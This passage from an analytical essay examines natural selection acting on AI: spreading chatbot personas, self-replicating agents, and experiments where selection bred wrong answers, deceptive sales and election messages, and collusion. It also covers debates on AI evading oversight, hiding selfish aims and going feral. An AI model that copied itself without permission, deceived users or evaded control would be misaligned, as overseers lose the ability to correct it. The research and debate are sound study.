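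It is also unclear how much copying contributed to the personas. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, partly because users were upset to find other people posting what they thought were their own discoveries. Sperber's objection applies here too. If one model tends to write about spirals whenever a conversation turns mystical, thousands of users will get similar personas without passing anything on. Researchers could look for descent as Bennett, Li and Ma did with chain letters, by checking whether peculiar wording in one seed turns up in later ones.

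Whether the personas should be called "parasitic" depends on whether they harm their users. Lopez thinks most of them did, by encouraging false beliefs, though she also says many cases were fairly benign and the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. She left out most details of what the users believed, to protect the users from unwanted attention. A reader objected that this made ordinary motives look like infection. In the reader's view, someone who believes that a conscious being is trapped in a computer, and that posting its messages will help, is acting out of misguided altruism. The reader compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that makes people build large halls and read it aloud, without mentioning what Christians believe.

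Another reader answered that the personas which spread best will claim to be conscious whether or not they are. That is plausible, but such personas would spread because their claims move people, so the explanation still depends on what users believe. Users' good intentions don't rule out parasitism, because kind people can be badly hurt by something they are trying to help.

The personas spread more slowly from August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model that most readily produced them, though Lopez's impression was that the number of people affected was still growing. Lopez thinks the withdrawal was the likely cause of the slowdown, although the epidemic model also predicts one when susceptible people run short. Users protested, and OpenAI brought the model back within days. Their protest suggests one way that attachment to a persona can help to preserve it.

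### Predictions from parasite biology

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) asks what would follow if the comparison with parasites were right. In the essay's account, the replicator is the pattern of text and ideas that passes between people and models, and the persona is a symptom of it. A persona could then be sincere and gentle while the pattern behind it spread in ways that harmed users. Personas' expressions of suffering might be common because they get people to pass the pattern on.

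The essay's main argument is that the amount of harm should depend on the route by which a pattern spreads:

| Route | Expected harm to users |
|---|---|
| A long private relationship with one user | Low, because the user has to keep coming back |
| Users who post about the persona | Higher, because they need to function only long enough to post |
| Text that ends up in the training data of later models | Higher still, because one upload may be enough |
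| Messages between AI systems | No limit from selection, because no human has to pass anything on |

This repeats the reasoning about vertical and horizontal transmission and has the same weakness, since a pattern can spread widely because people find it useful. The essay also notes that posts by a visibly unwell user can put others off, although a dramatic breakdown attracts attention.

*Persona Parasitology* makes several predictions. Variants should specialise in how they spread, with some keeping long relationships going and others spreading quickly on particular sites. Features that help a persona get copied, such as asking for continued existence or for AI rights, should last longer than decorative ones such as spirals. If companies try to suppress the personas, less recognisable ones should appear within months. Harm should become more uneven, with many mild cases, some severe ones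 and fewer in between.

According to the essay, it would be evidence against strong selection if the personas still look much the same in late 2026. That date has arrived, but the essay gives no starting count of variants for comparison. It also includes the caveat that specialisation may take longer if few people are affected, which makes a negative result easy to explain away.

Critics of the essay doubt that selection among copies shaped the personas at all. One reader thinks the model learned in training to produce vaguely spiritual text because it pleased certain users. The reader's evidence is that new cases seemed to stop appearing on a large scale when GPT-4o disappeared, whereas a pattern that could work in any model should have moved to another. Lopez did find personas that users had transferred to other models, but nearly all of them had started in ChatGPT. On this evidence, training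 better explains why the personas appeared, though copying between users may explain some of their later spread.

### Agents that could copy themselves

A Spiral Persona needs a person to pass it on, but *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) discusses AI agents that might spread without one. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as sending messages or renting a server. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source system, a few text files totalling about 50 kilobytes distinguish one agent from another. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, so copying an agent's files is far easier than stealing the model it runs on.

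In the essay's harmless example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its files across and starts the new agent. If agents began doing this without anyone's permission, those that survived and spread would become more common. Changes to their files would be inherited variation, and a capable agent could also rewrite its files deliberately to spread better. Whether its personality was "fake" would not matter, just as it didn't matter to the spread of the chain letter whether General Walsh really died after breaking the chain.

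Such an agent would have to pay for its server and for access to a language model, perhaps with money from odd jobs or scams. Hosting companies, model providers and payment services could each try to cut it off, but this would be much harder if it used an open model on a network that nobody controlled. According to the essay, the damage would probably be like that of computer viruses, including fraud and spam, and a catastrophe is unlikely.

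The essay, published in March 2026, described all this as a threat that hadn't yet materialised. Agents could already perform many of the separate steps, but the essay gave no example of a population of them reproducing and evolving without human help. It mentioned a service that claimed to offer agents a place to run outside anyone's control, but said the service was probably a cryptocurrency scam.

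### Why people might welcome their replacement

Some ideas about AI also spread among people without help from chatbots. One is successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, or at least inevitable. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) tries to explain its appeal without first asking whether it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous but also want to think of themselves as good. Successionism removes this conflict by letting them see themselves as heroes of progress.

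Kulveit expects such a view to form from ideas that are already popular. People have long described machines as humanity's children, called technological progress unstoppable, and condemned humans for their cruelty. Campaigns against racism have taught many people to distrust anyone who denies outsiders moral standing, and successionists can extend that distrust to anyone who puts humans before machines. Kulveit adds that AI personas may help spread the view, because those that claim to be conscious tend to attract people who defend them.

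Readers objected that explaining why an idea spreads doesn't refute it. People may believe something because it comforts them and still be right. Several pointed out that the same kind of explanation applies to Kulveit's own side, since warning of an AI catastrophe can also make people feel heroic or feel that they know an important secret. If such explanations were enough to discredit a belief, they would discredit almost every belief.

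Kulveit agrees that ideas can spread because they are useful or accurate, and says he has similar concerns about the movement that warns of catastrophe. He thinks successionism is different because almost no philosophers endorse it and its usual arguments contain obvious mistakes. But that is a judgement about the arguments, and his critics wanted him to start with those. Explaining why an idea appeals to people can give them a reason to check their own thinking, but they still have to examine the arguments to find out whether the idea is true.

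His explanation of the spread is also untested. He quotes prominent people who hold such views, but gives no figures on how common the views are or whether they are growing. He says the tension should be strongest among people closest to AI development, so a survey could check whether successionism is more common among them. If it is, the reason could also be that people who expect great things from AI are more likely to work on it.

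## Experiments with language-model agents under selection

Nobody controlled how users copied and posted the ChatGPT personas of 2025, so it is hard to tell how much selection shaped them. In an experiment, researchers can decide what passes from one generation of AI agents to the next, which agents leave copies, and how long the process runs. Agents usually inherit text. A language model's behaviour depends on its prompt (the instructions and other text it receives before it answers), so a population of agents can evolve even if they all run on the same model.

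### Advice from the survivors

In an early experiment of this kind, Vallinder and Hughes (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 2024) had twelve agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents pair off at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give the other. The recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay a donor directly. But donors can see what their partner gave last time, what the agent who received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. Cooperation must therefore depend on reputation, as in Nowak's indirect reciprocity.

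Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play a game over ten generations, and ran this five times with each of three models. All the agents in a run used the same model. Each agent wrote a short strategy before playing. After 12 rounds, the richest six agents went on to the next generation, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading those of the survivors. The agents knew that the richest half would survive.

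Agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew richer on average from one generation to the next, while those running on OpenAI's GPT-4o became slightly poorer in all five runs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave mixed results, and several runs improved before cooperation crashed. Cooperation also failed in two of Claude's five runs. The first generation in those runs gave away 44% and 47% of its resources on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold below which cooperation can't get started, like the one for rare reciprocators, but five runs are too few to establish it.

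In another version, donors could punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer than without the option. Claude's agents ended up richer with the option, although they punished only about once in 1,700 encounters. Either the threat of punishment was enough to make them richer, or Claude was luckier in those runs.

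It is uncertain how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. Each new agent writes its own strategy based on six old ones, rather than copying one exactly. If Claude tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, generosity would rise even if a random half of the agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves. In Claude's best run, new agents often gave more than the survivors they had learned from, while GPT-4o's new agents often gave less.

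### A market for wrong answers

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this problem. Its twenty agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

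Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, mistakes were free but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent that went bankrupt left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". In the control there was no money, and each round two random agents made way for rewritten copies of other random agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times:

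| | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The improvement without selection wasn't statistically significant, but it was large enough that rewriting alone may explain part of the rise to 94%. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence that selection had an effect, because selection had to overcome any tendency of rewriting to raise the figure.

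Wrong answers became common in the second market even though nothing rewarded them. A model is more likely to get a sum right if it writes out its working, but doing so uses tokens. At first an agent lost about 200 units a round and went bankrupt in about five rounds, so prompts that discouraged working had a large advantage. One later prompt included the line "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

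The agents never learned how the market paid them or whether their answers were right, so none of them could have planned this. Spiegelman's RNA similarly lost the genes for infection when selection favoured only copying speed. The agents became useless, which harms customers only if they keep paying for answers they can't check.

### Tournaments between models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, copied whole players instead of prompts. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Most began with two copies each of twelve players, of which ten were fixed rules such as tit-for-tat and two were language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. Each tournament had five phases, and every player met every other. Between phases, they multiplied the number of copies of each type by the square of its score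 relative to the average, then rounded the results and kept the total at 24. There was no mutation, except that one tournament kept reintroducing a random player, so selection could only change the number of copies of each type.

The tournaments differed mainly in the chance that a match would end after each round. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat players can hold off constant defectors only if the chance of another round is at least one half. The newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, did as follows:

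| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini copies at the end | OpenAI copies at the end | Most successful player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | A rule that guesses the opponent's strategy (7 copies) |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | None, as no numbers changed |
| 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini |

When matches were likely to end at once, Gemini cooperated in only 2% of its moves and survived, while the OpenAI model cooperated in 96% and died out. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. These results fit the theory, and they show that the behaviour a model learns in training can be badly suited to the conditions it meets.

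Payne and Alloui-Cros regard the unchanging population in the 25% tournament as an equilibrium. Rounding may partly explain the lack of change, since a type with two copies needed a score about 12% above average to earn a third. They ran each tournament only once, so small differences, such as three copies versus two, mean little.

In the last tournament, four copies each of the Google and OpenAI models played against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the guessing rule and a random player, and each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of their moves. Claude was the most forgiving, returning to cooperation 63% of the time after a partner had exploited it, yet it finished with five copies, compared with six for the Google model and three for the OpenAI model. Forgiveness evidently did not hurt Claude much among players who mostly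 cooperated.

### Hundreds of assistants in large groups

The tournaments matched players in pairs, so each could retaliate against the other. Willis, Zhao and colleagues studied larger groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to write strategies for three games, with "Collective" instructions such as "altruistic" or "Selfish" ones such as "opportunistic". The model then turned each strategy into a program, which gave the researchers 9,216 programs.

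They next simulated 512 users, each of whom chooses a model and an attitude for an AI assistant. In every generation, the assistants play in random groups. Each user then looks at one other user and may copy that person's model and attitude, with a higher probability if the other user earned more. The copier doesn't get the same program, only another one written by the same model with the same attitude. A few choices also change at random. After 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, the results were:

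| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is measured on a scale from 0%, the worst total payoff the group could get, to 100%, the best. In all three games, large groups ended up mostly selfish and did badly.

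Chance explains part of the difference. Many of the Collective programs cooperate only if enough others do, so they earn most when they meet each other. If half the users choose Collective, one in eight of them will have only Collective partners in a group of four, but almost none will in a group of 64. Incentives also changed with group size. The common fund doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so contributors get back half of their own contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64.

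The assistants are anonymous, can't punish anyone or choose their partners, and see only how many others cooperated in the last round. Theory already predicts that cooperation is hard to sustain under these conditions. The study adds that instructing assistants to be altruistic doesn't solve the problem, because users who see selfish assistants earning more stop giving those instructions. Willis and colleagues present the result as a warning rather than a forecast, since real users also have habits and loyalties.

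### Training a model to win customers and votes

Selection can also change the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and twenty copies of GPT-4o mini, each playing a reader with a different biography, chose between them.

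El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They made one pass through 1,024 items for each task, so the procedure resembles a single generation of selection. They compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items and had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of harm.

In the table, "gain" is how far above 50% the trained model's share of wins was when it competed with its untrained version, in percentage points. The other figures are the percentage of messages with the harm named on the left:

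| Task and harm | Model | Harm before | Gain, winners only | Harm, winners only | Gain, with comments | Harm, with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 0.08 | 1.43 | 0.52 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 6.26 | 2.41 | 5.93 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 2.41 | 6.97 | 3.04 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 4.16 | 6.41 | 4.87 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 2.41 | 30.01 | 3.04 | 29.87 |
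| | Llama | 23.02 | 4.16 | 24.45 | 4.87 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 5.44 | 3.97 | 7.51 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 2.82 | 6.64 | 2.43 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | Qwen | 1.60 | 5.44 | 1.69 | 7.51 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 2.82 | 1.24 | 2.43 | 1.37 |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models were told to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The worst result was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled as engagement rose by 7.5 points.

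But success and harm didn't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while winning almost no extra customers, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. The abstract makes the link between success and harm look more consistent than it is. For elections, it combines results from two models, pairing Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation.

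El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. The gains were larger in sales and elections. The harm depends partly on who is judging. Misrepresentation and populism again rose by nearly a fifth on average, but disinformation about candidates didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that the deception persuaded people. These comparisons are between trained and untrained models. Training a model on randomly chosen messages, like the control in the arithmetic market, would show how much of the harm comes from the training itself.

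### Agents that learn from their own results

An agent can also change without copying between agents or new training. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), each agent's prompt includes a record of its past choices and rewards, which affects what it does next. Any selection is therefore among one agent's possible behaviours.

Han and colleagues let agents solve mathematical problems with a coding tool, for a deduction of 0.7 points, or without it, for a deduction of 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. They gave the agents up to five rounds of easy problems and tested them on hard ones. The model Qwen3-4B reduced its tool use from 45% to 25% of the time. Two versions trained to use the tool more started at 59% and 57% but fell to 29% and 17%. Their accuracy on hard problems also fell, from 62% to 49% and from 59% to 45%,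 which left both slightly below the original model.

The researchers describe this as a drift towards self-interest. However, using the tool on a hard problem raises an agent's expected score if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. If the tool helped that much, the agents were losing points by skipping it, and the change was a bad habit they had learned from easy problems.

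In another experiment, eight agents chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while the other agents kept what they had. Collusion spread over three rounds when it needed only two or four agents, but declined, often almost to zero, when it needed six or eight. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion lowered the rate from 77% to 57% or 36%, depending on the method, but the rate then climbed again as agents saw others succeed.

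In the example that Han and colleagues describe in detail, "colluding" meant sharing information, and the number of colluding agents rose from five to seven to eight. This is a success for cooperation within the group, but whether it is harmful depends on how it affects outsiders. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a clearer case, a 2026 study by Yingtao Tian in which another model wrote advice for two competing sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices. They also describe an experiment by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

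### What the results depend on

Results depend greatly on the model. In the donor game, under the same rules, cooperation grew with one model, stagnated with another and declined with a third. Among the newer models that Willis and colleagues tested, Gemini's Selfish programs maintained good welfare in the common fund game when they played only each other, whereas GPT's produced nearly the worst possible outcome. These models played different games from those in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, so the study doesn't show whether newer versions of Claude would still cooperate in a donor game. A model's name also doesn't reliably predict its behaviour, since Gemini was the most ruthless language model in the 2025 tournaments.

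Cooperation also depends on the information in the prompt. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only the partner's last donation instead of three rounds of history, cooperation grew less with Claude and stopped growing with Gemini. Changing the multiplier on donations from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change the overall pattern.

The selection rule can override both. The same model with the same starting prompt became accurate in one arithmetic market and useless in the other. Researchers can also select directly for good behaviour, as Muir did with his hens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment called Evolutionary Agent in which agents that conformed better to a desired norm were more likely to reproduce, and the norm spread. This is evidence of what a breeder can achieve, but the researchers had chosen the direction of the norms in advance.

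It is also unclear whether the behaviour that spreads in these populations is a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a norm rests on people's expectations of each other, which studies of language-model societies don't measure. Agents that cooperate out of a habit from training may behave exactly like agents that cooperate because they expect others to do the same, until a newcomer starts cheating.

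### Varying the speed of copying

None of these experiments varies how fast strategies spread compared with how fast agents can punish or leave a cheat. Willis and colleagues come closest by changing how strongly differences in earnings affect copying. Their results were sensitive to this, although large groups remained riskier than small ones. But this changes how reliably users copy the more successful person, not how often they copy. Their users also had no way to punish or avoid a cheat, so the experiment could not test whether strategies spread faster than users can respond.

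To test the claim about speed, researchers could let agents play a donor game repeatedly with several partners, and separately set how often an agent can copy a richer agent's strategy and how often it can drop a partner and find a new one. If the model by Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts applies here, the ratio of the two rates should determine which strategy wins, and doubling both should change only the timing. If the outcome depended only on how fast agents copied, or on neither rate, the model would be wrong about such agents.

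The experiment would also need runs in which agents copy strategies at random, to measure the effect of rewriting alone. Each run should start with a few exploitative strategies and continue long after they peak, since otherwise a temporary lead would look permanent. A second version could let agents punish partners instead of leaving them, or delay telling agents how a partner had behaved.

Testing every combination of four copying speeds and four speeds of changing partners, with twenty runs of each, would take 320 runs. Vallinder and Hughes paid about $10 a run for their most expensive model, so the total would be around $3,300. Larger populations, longer runs and the random-copying control would raise that, but cost is probably not the main reason the studies above don't include such a result.

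## Whether AI systems are under natural selection

In the experiments with language-model agents, researchers decided which agents were copied, but nobody decides this for AI as a whole. Companies build new systems partly from old ones, customers choose between them, and competitors imitate whatever sells. Since 2023 a small group of AI researchers, philosophers and biologists has debated whether this process is natural selection in any worrying sense.

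### Two premises and a conclusion

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks started the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish. He uses "selfish" in its evolutionary sense, for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. An AI that takes over somebody's job can be selfish in this sense without intending anything.

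The first premise rests on Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. New systems resemble older ones even when developers train them from scratch, since developers reuse designs, data and training methods. And some systems spread more than others. All of this is hard to deny, but the conditions are easy to meet. Web browsers meet them too, as Hendrycks points out. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer, for example, so meeting the conditions doesn't by itself make a technology dangerous to humanity.

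The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, and Hendrycks gives several reasons why harmful traits might help an AI to spread. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and has some extra options, so it will do better whenever an undetected crime would be profitable. An AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. A system that would be very disruptive to remove is more likely to be running a year later than one that is easy to switch off. These traits can spread without anyone wanting them, as long as buyers prefer the systems that have them.

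Hendrycks thinks competition has already eroded safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could read. Later systems learned from data, and their developers can't fully explain or predict what they do. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence about selfishness in AI systems, since a system can be hard to understand and still do what its users ask.

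### Cooperation that leaves people out

Selection might produce cooperative AIs, as it has produced a great deal of cooperation in nature, but Hendrycks argues that the usual mechanisms would make them cooperate with each other and not with people. Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer. If AIs became better than humans at everything, they would gain little by trading favours with us, much as we gain little by cooperating with ravens.

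Kinship would help even less, because an AI shares almost no heritable information with a human. (Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) But two copies of the same model may be identical. If so, their relatedness is 1, and selection favours one copy helping another whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses.

One reply is that groups of altruistic AIs could outcompete groups of selfish ones, as Millidge's argument about competition would suggest. Hendrycks accepts that competition between groups can favour kindness within them, but sees no reason why the winning groups would include people. If the humans in a group use more than they contribute, a group of AIs without humans will grow faster. Competition between groups could also make AIs more hostile to outsiders, which fits the simulations of Choi and Bowles.

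At present, though, AIs don't form groups of their own that compete for survival. A company's AI depends on engineers and paying customers, and the state can shut the company down, so an AI that cheats people may lose to one that serves them. The reply is therefore partly right while people control the money and the machines, but Hendrycks is mostly worried about what happens once they no longer do.

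He also considers whether more intelligent AIs would be more moral. For that to protect us, AIs would have to be able to discover moral truths through reason, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the AIs would have to act on them. Even a sincerely moral AI could be dangerous. If it aimed to create as much pleasure as possible, it might decide that digital minds could produce more pleasure than humans with the same energy.

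### Dogs and their breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding, in which people often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, which produced many meek and obedient breeds. But Hendrycks's evidence for selfishness comes from blind selection, where no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces.

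Boudry and Friederich focus on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. They therefore regard AI as domesticated, with developers selecting systems to please themselves and their customers. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would become feral, like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

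Proponents of the view that AI is being domesticated acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, which depends on what the breeders want. Breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems for killing.

Boudry and Friederich give aviation and nuclear power as examples of dangerous technologies that became safer in competitive markets. Passengers care about safety, and airlines that neglect it can suffer badly. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well than they understand a reactor.

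Plane crashes are also public, and investigators can usually find out who was at fault, but if an AI adviser led millions of people to make slightly worse decisions, they might never notice. In a small example of this problem, Pilgrim and colleagues ran an arithmetic market in which they controlled every act of copying. Wrong answers still took over in one version because it had no check on whether answers were correct. Control of reproduction protects people only if whoever has it can tell good systems from bad ones and has a reason to prefer the good ones.

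This also weakens Boudry and Friederich's answer to the worry that a clever AI might realise what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfish aims. They reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, which is what the evolutionary argument was supposed to explain. That is a fair answer if the AI is plotting, but selection can also favour deceptive behaviour in an AI that isn't. El and Zou's trained models made up facts about products, which they could have done without hidden aims.

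### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

*Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, discusses AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It is by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses; Luc Steels, an AI researcher; and Eörs Szathmáry, who co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, as it did inside Tierra. Unlike Hendrycks, they don't claim that AI is already evolving freely, but they think current research is moving in that direction and that breeding may not stay under control.

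Selection acts at several stages of an AI system's life. Even if a company selects for docility, a social media platform may then favour whatever keeps users engaged, and criminals may choose whatever is best at attacking computers. Suppose a company's tests let through manipulative variants half as often as honest ones, but users keep the manipulative ones three times as often. If developers base new systems on those that users kept, the ratio of manipulative to honest variants grows by a factor of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 each generation. Starting from 1%, manipulative variants would make up about 37% after ten generations. To reverse this, the company would have to let them through less than a third as often as honest ones.

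They also object to the comparison with dogs and cattle. Farmers mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help an animal escape. According to a figure caption reproduced in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, developers will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode the control that breeding depends on. An AI could also be dangerous without being more intelligent than humans, just as the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence.

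Their third argument is that good but imperfect control can select for AI programs that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose AI programs are spreading without permission, and a clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of copies that are better at hiding. The ratio of better-hidden to ordinary copies then grows tenfold in each round. If the survivors multiply again between rounds, better-hidden copies that start as one in a million will be half the population after six rounds.

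AI could also evolve faster than bacteria. Bacteria can pick up resistance genes from unrelated species without waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports the three scientists' view that a language model might work out what it needs to survive, then find and add the code.

### Boudry's objections

Boudry answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he later condensed into a commentary for *PNAS*. He argues that when many people select AI for different purposes, they are still acting as breeders. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate choices of thousands of people, which led in many directions. Such variety should make it less likely that all AI becomes selfish in the same way. This is a good point about hobbyists but less convincing about large platforms, because nearly all of them want people's attention.

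Boudry accepts that businesses may breed AI to be addictive, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes. But he says the harm then comes from people who want to make money, so calling the AI selfish adds nothing. Even if he is right about who deserves the blame, that doesn't make the product less harmful or change the prediction that competition will spread it.

On intelligence, Boudry points to chess programs. Developers have improved them for decades, and they now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. This shows that greater ability doesn't automatically bring a desire for power. However, a chess program can only choose moves, so its skill can't affect who copies it or who switches it off. An agent that writes software and deals with people has many more ways to influence both, and the three scientists are concerned with such agents.

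Boudry is also sceptical of reports that language models deceive people. Models learn from human writing, so a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI might say. In biology, deception evolves because it helps the deceiver's genes to spread. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, he writes that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on its future propagation.

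That claim is too strong. If flattery keeps customers paying, the company has a reason to keep the model running and to build the same habit into the next one. Boudry is right, though, that one deceptive answer doesn't show this has happened. Researchers would need to find that more deceptive models left more successors and that those successors inherited the trait. Boudry adds that companies usually respond to obvious deception by retraining the model, which selects against deception.

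### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that even careful breeding can go wrong because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but disastrous failure. For example, if a system fails once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. If customers give the system ten million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

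Boudry correctly responds that breeders judged dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But the comparison understates how good tests of AI models need to be, because a badly bred dog can hurt only the people near it, whereas a widely used model can fail in the same way everywhere at once.

Müller and colleagues also cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or got into other computers and copied themselves there. They say that evolution didn't produce this ability. A program that makes identical copies isn't evolving, but self-copying would make an ecosystem scenario possible if the copies also varied and could keep going without people.

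Boudry agrees that somebody will probably release self-replicating AI eventually, by accident or on purpose, and that it would be hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting feral ones. A reader of his first essay added that feral dogs keep many of the friendly traits people bred into them, so feral AI might stay fairly docile. That would probably depend on how many generations passed, and AI generations could be very short.

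Boudry is also reassured that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. An AI that needed electricity and computers but not people would compete with humans for resources, however, and competitors do drive species extinct. Boudry himself gives the example of the large animals that Ice Age humans wiped out. He thinks AI is different because feral systems would face domesticated AIs as intelligent as themselves. So his optimism depends on the domesticated AIs staying loyal and at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

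The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues say that when the outcomes experts consider possible include the collapse of society, we should plan for the worst of them. Boudry answers that such caution also does harm, and he blames it for keeping countries on coal and gas instead of nuclear power. Neither argument helps establish how close AI is to evolving freely.

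Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone specifies measurements that show when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

We can apply the distinction to an existing system, Sakana AI's Darwin Gödel Machine. Decades ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the change was an improvement. *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such proofs are impractical, so Sakana AI's version tests each change instead.

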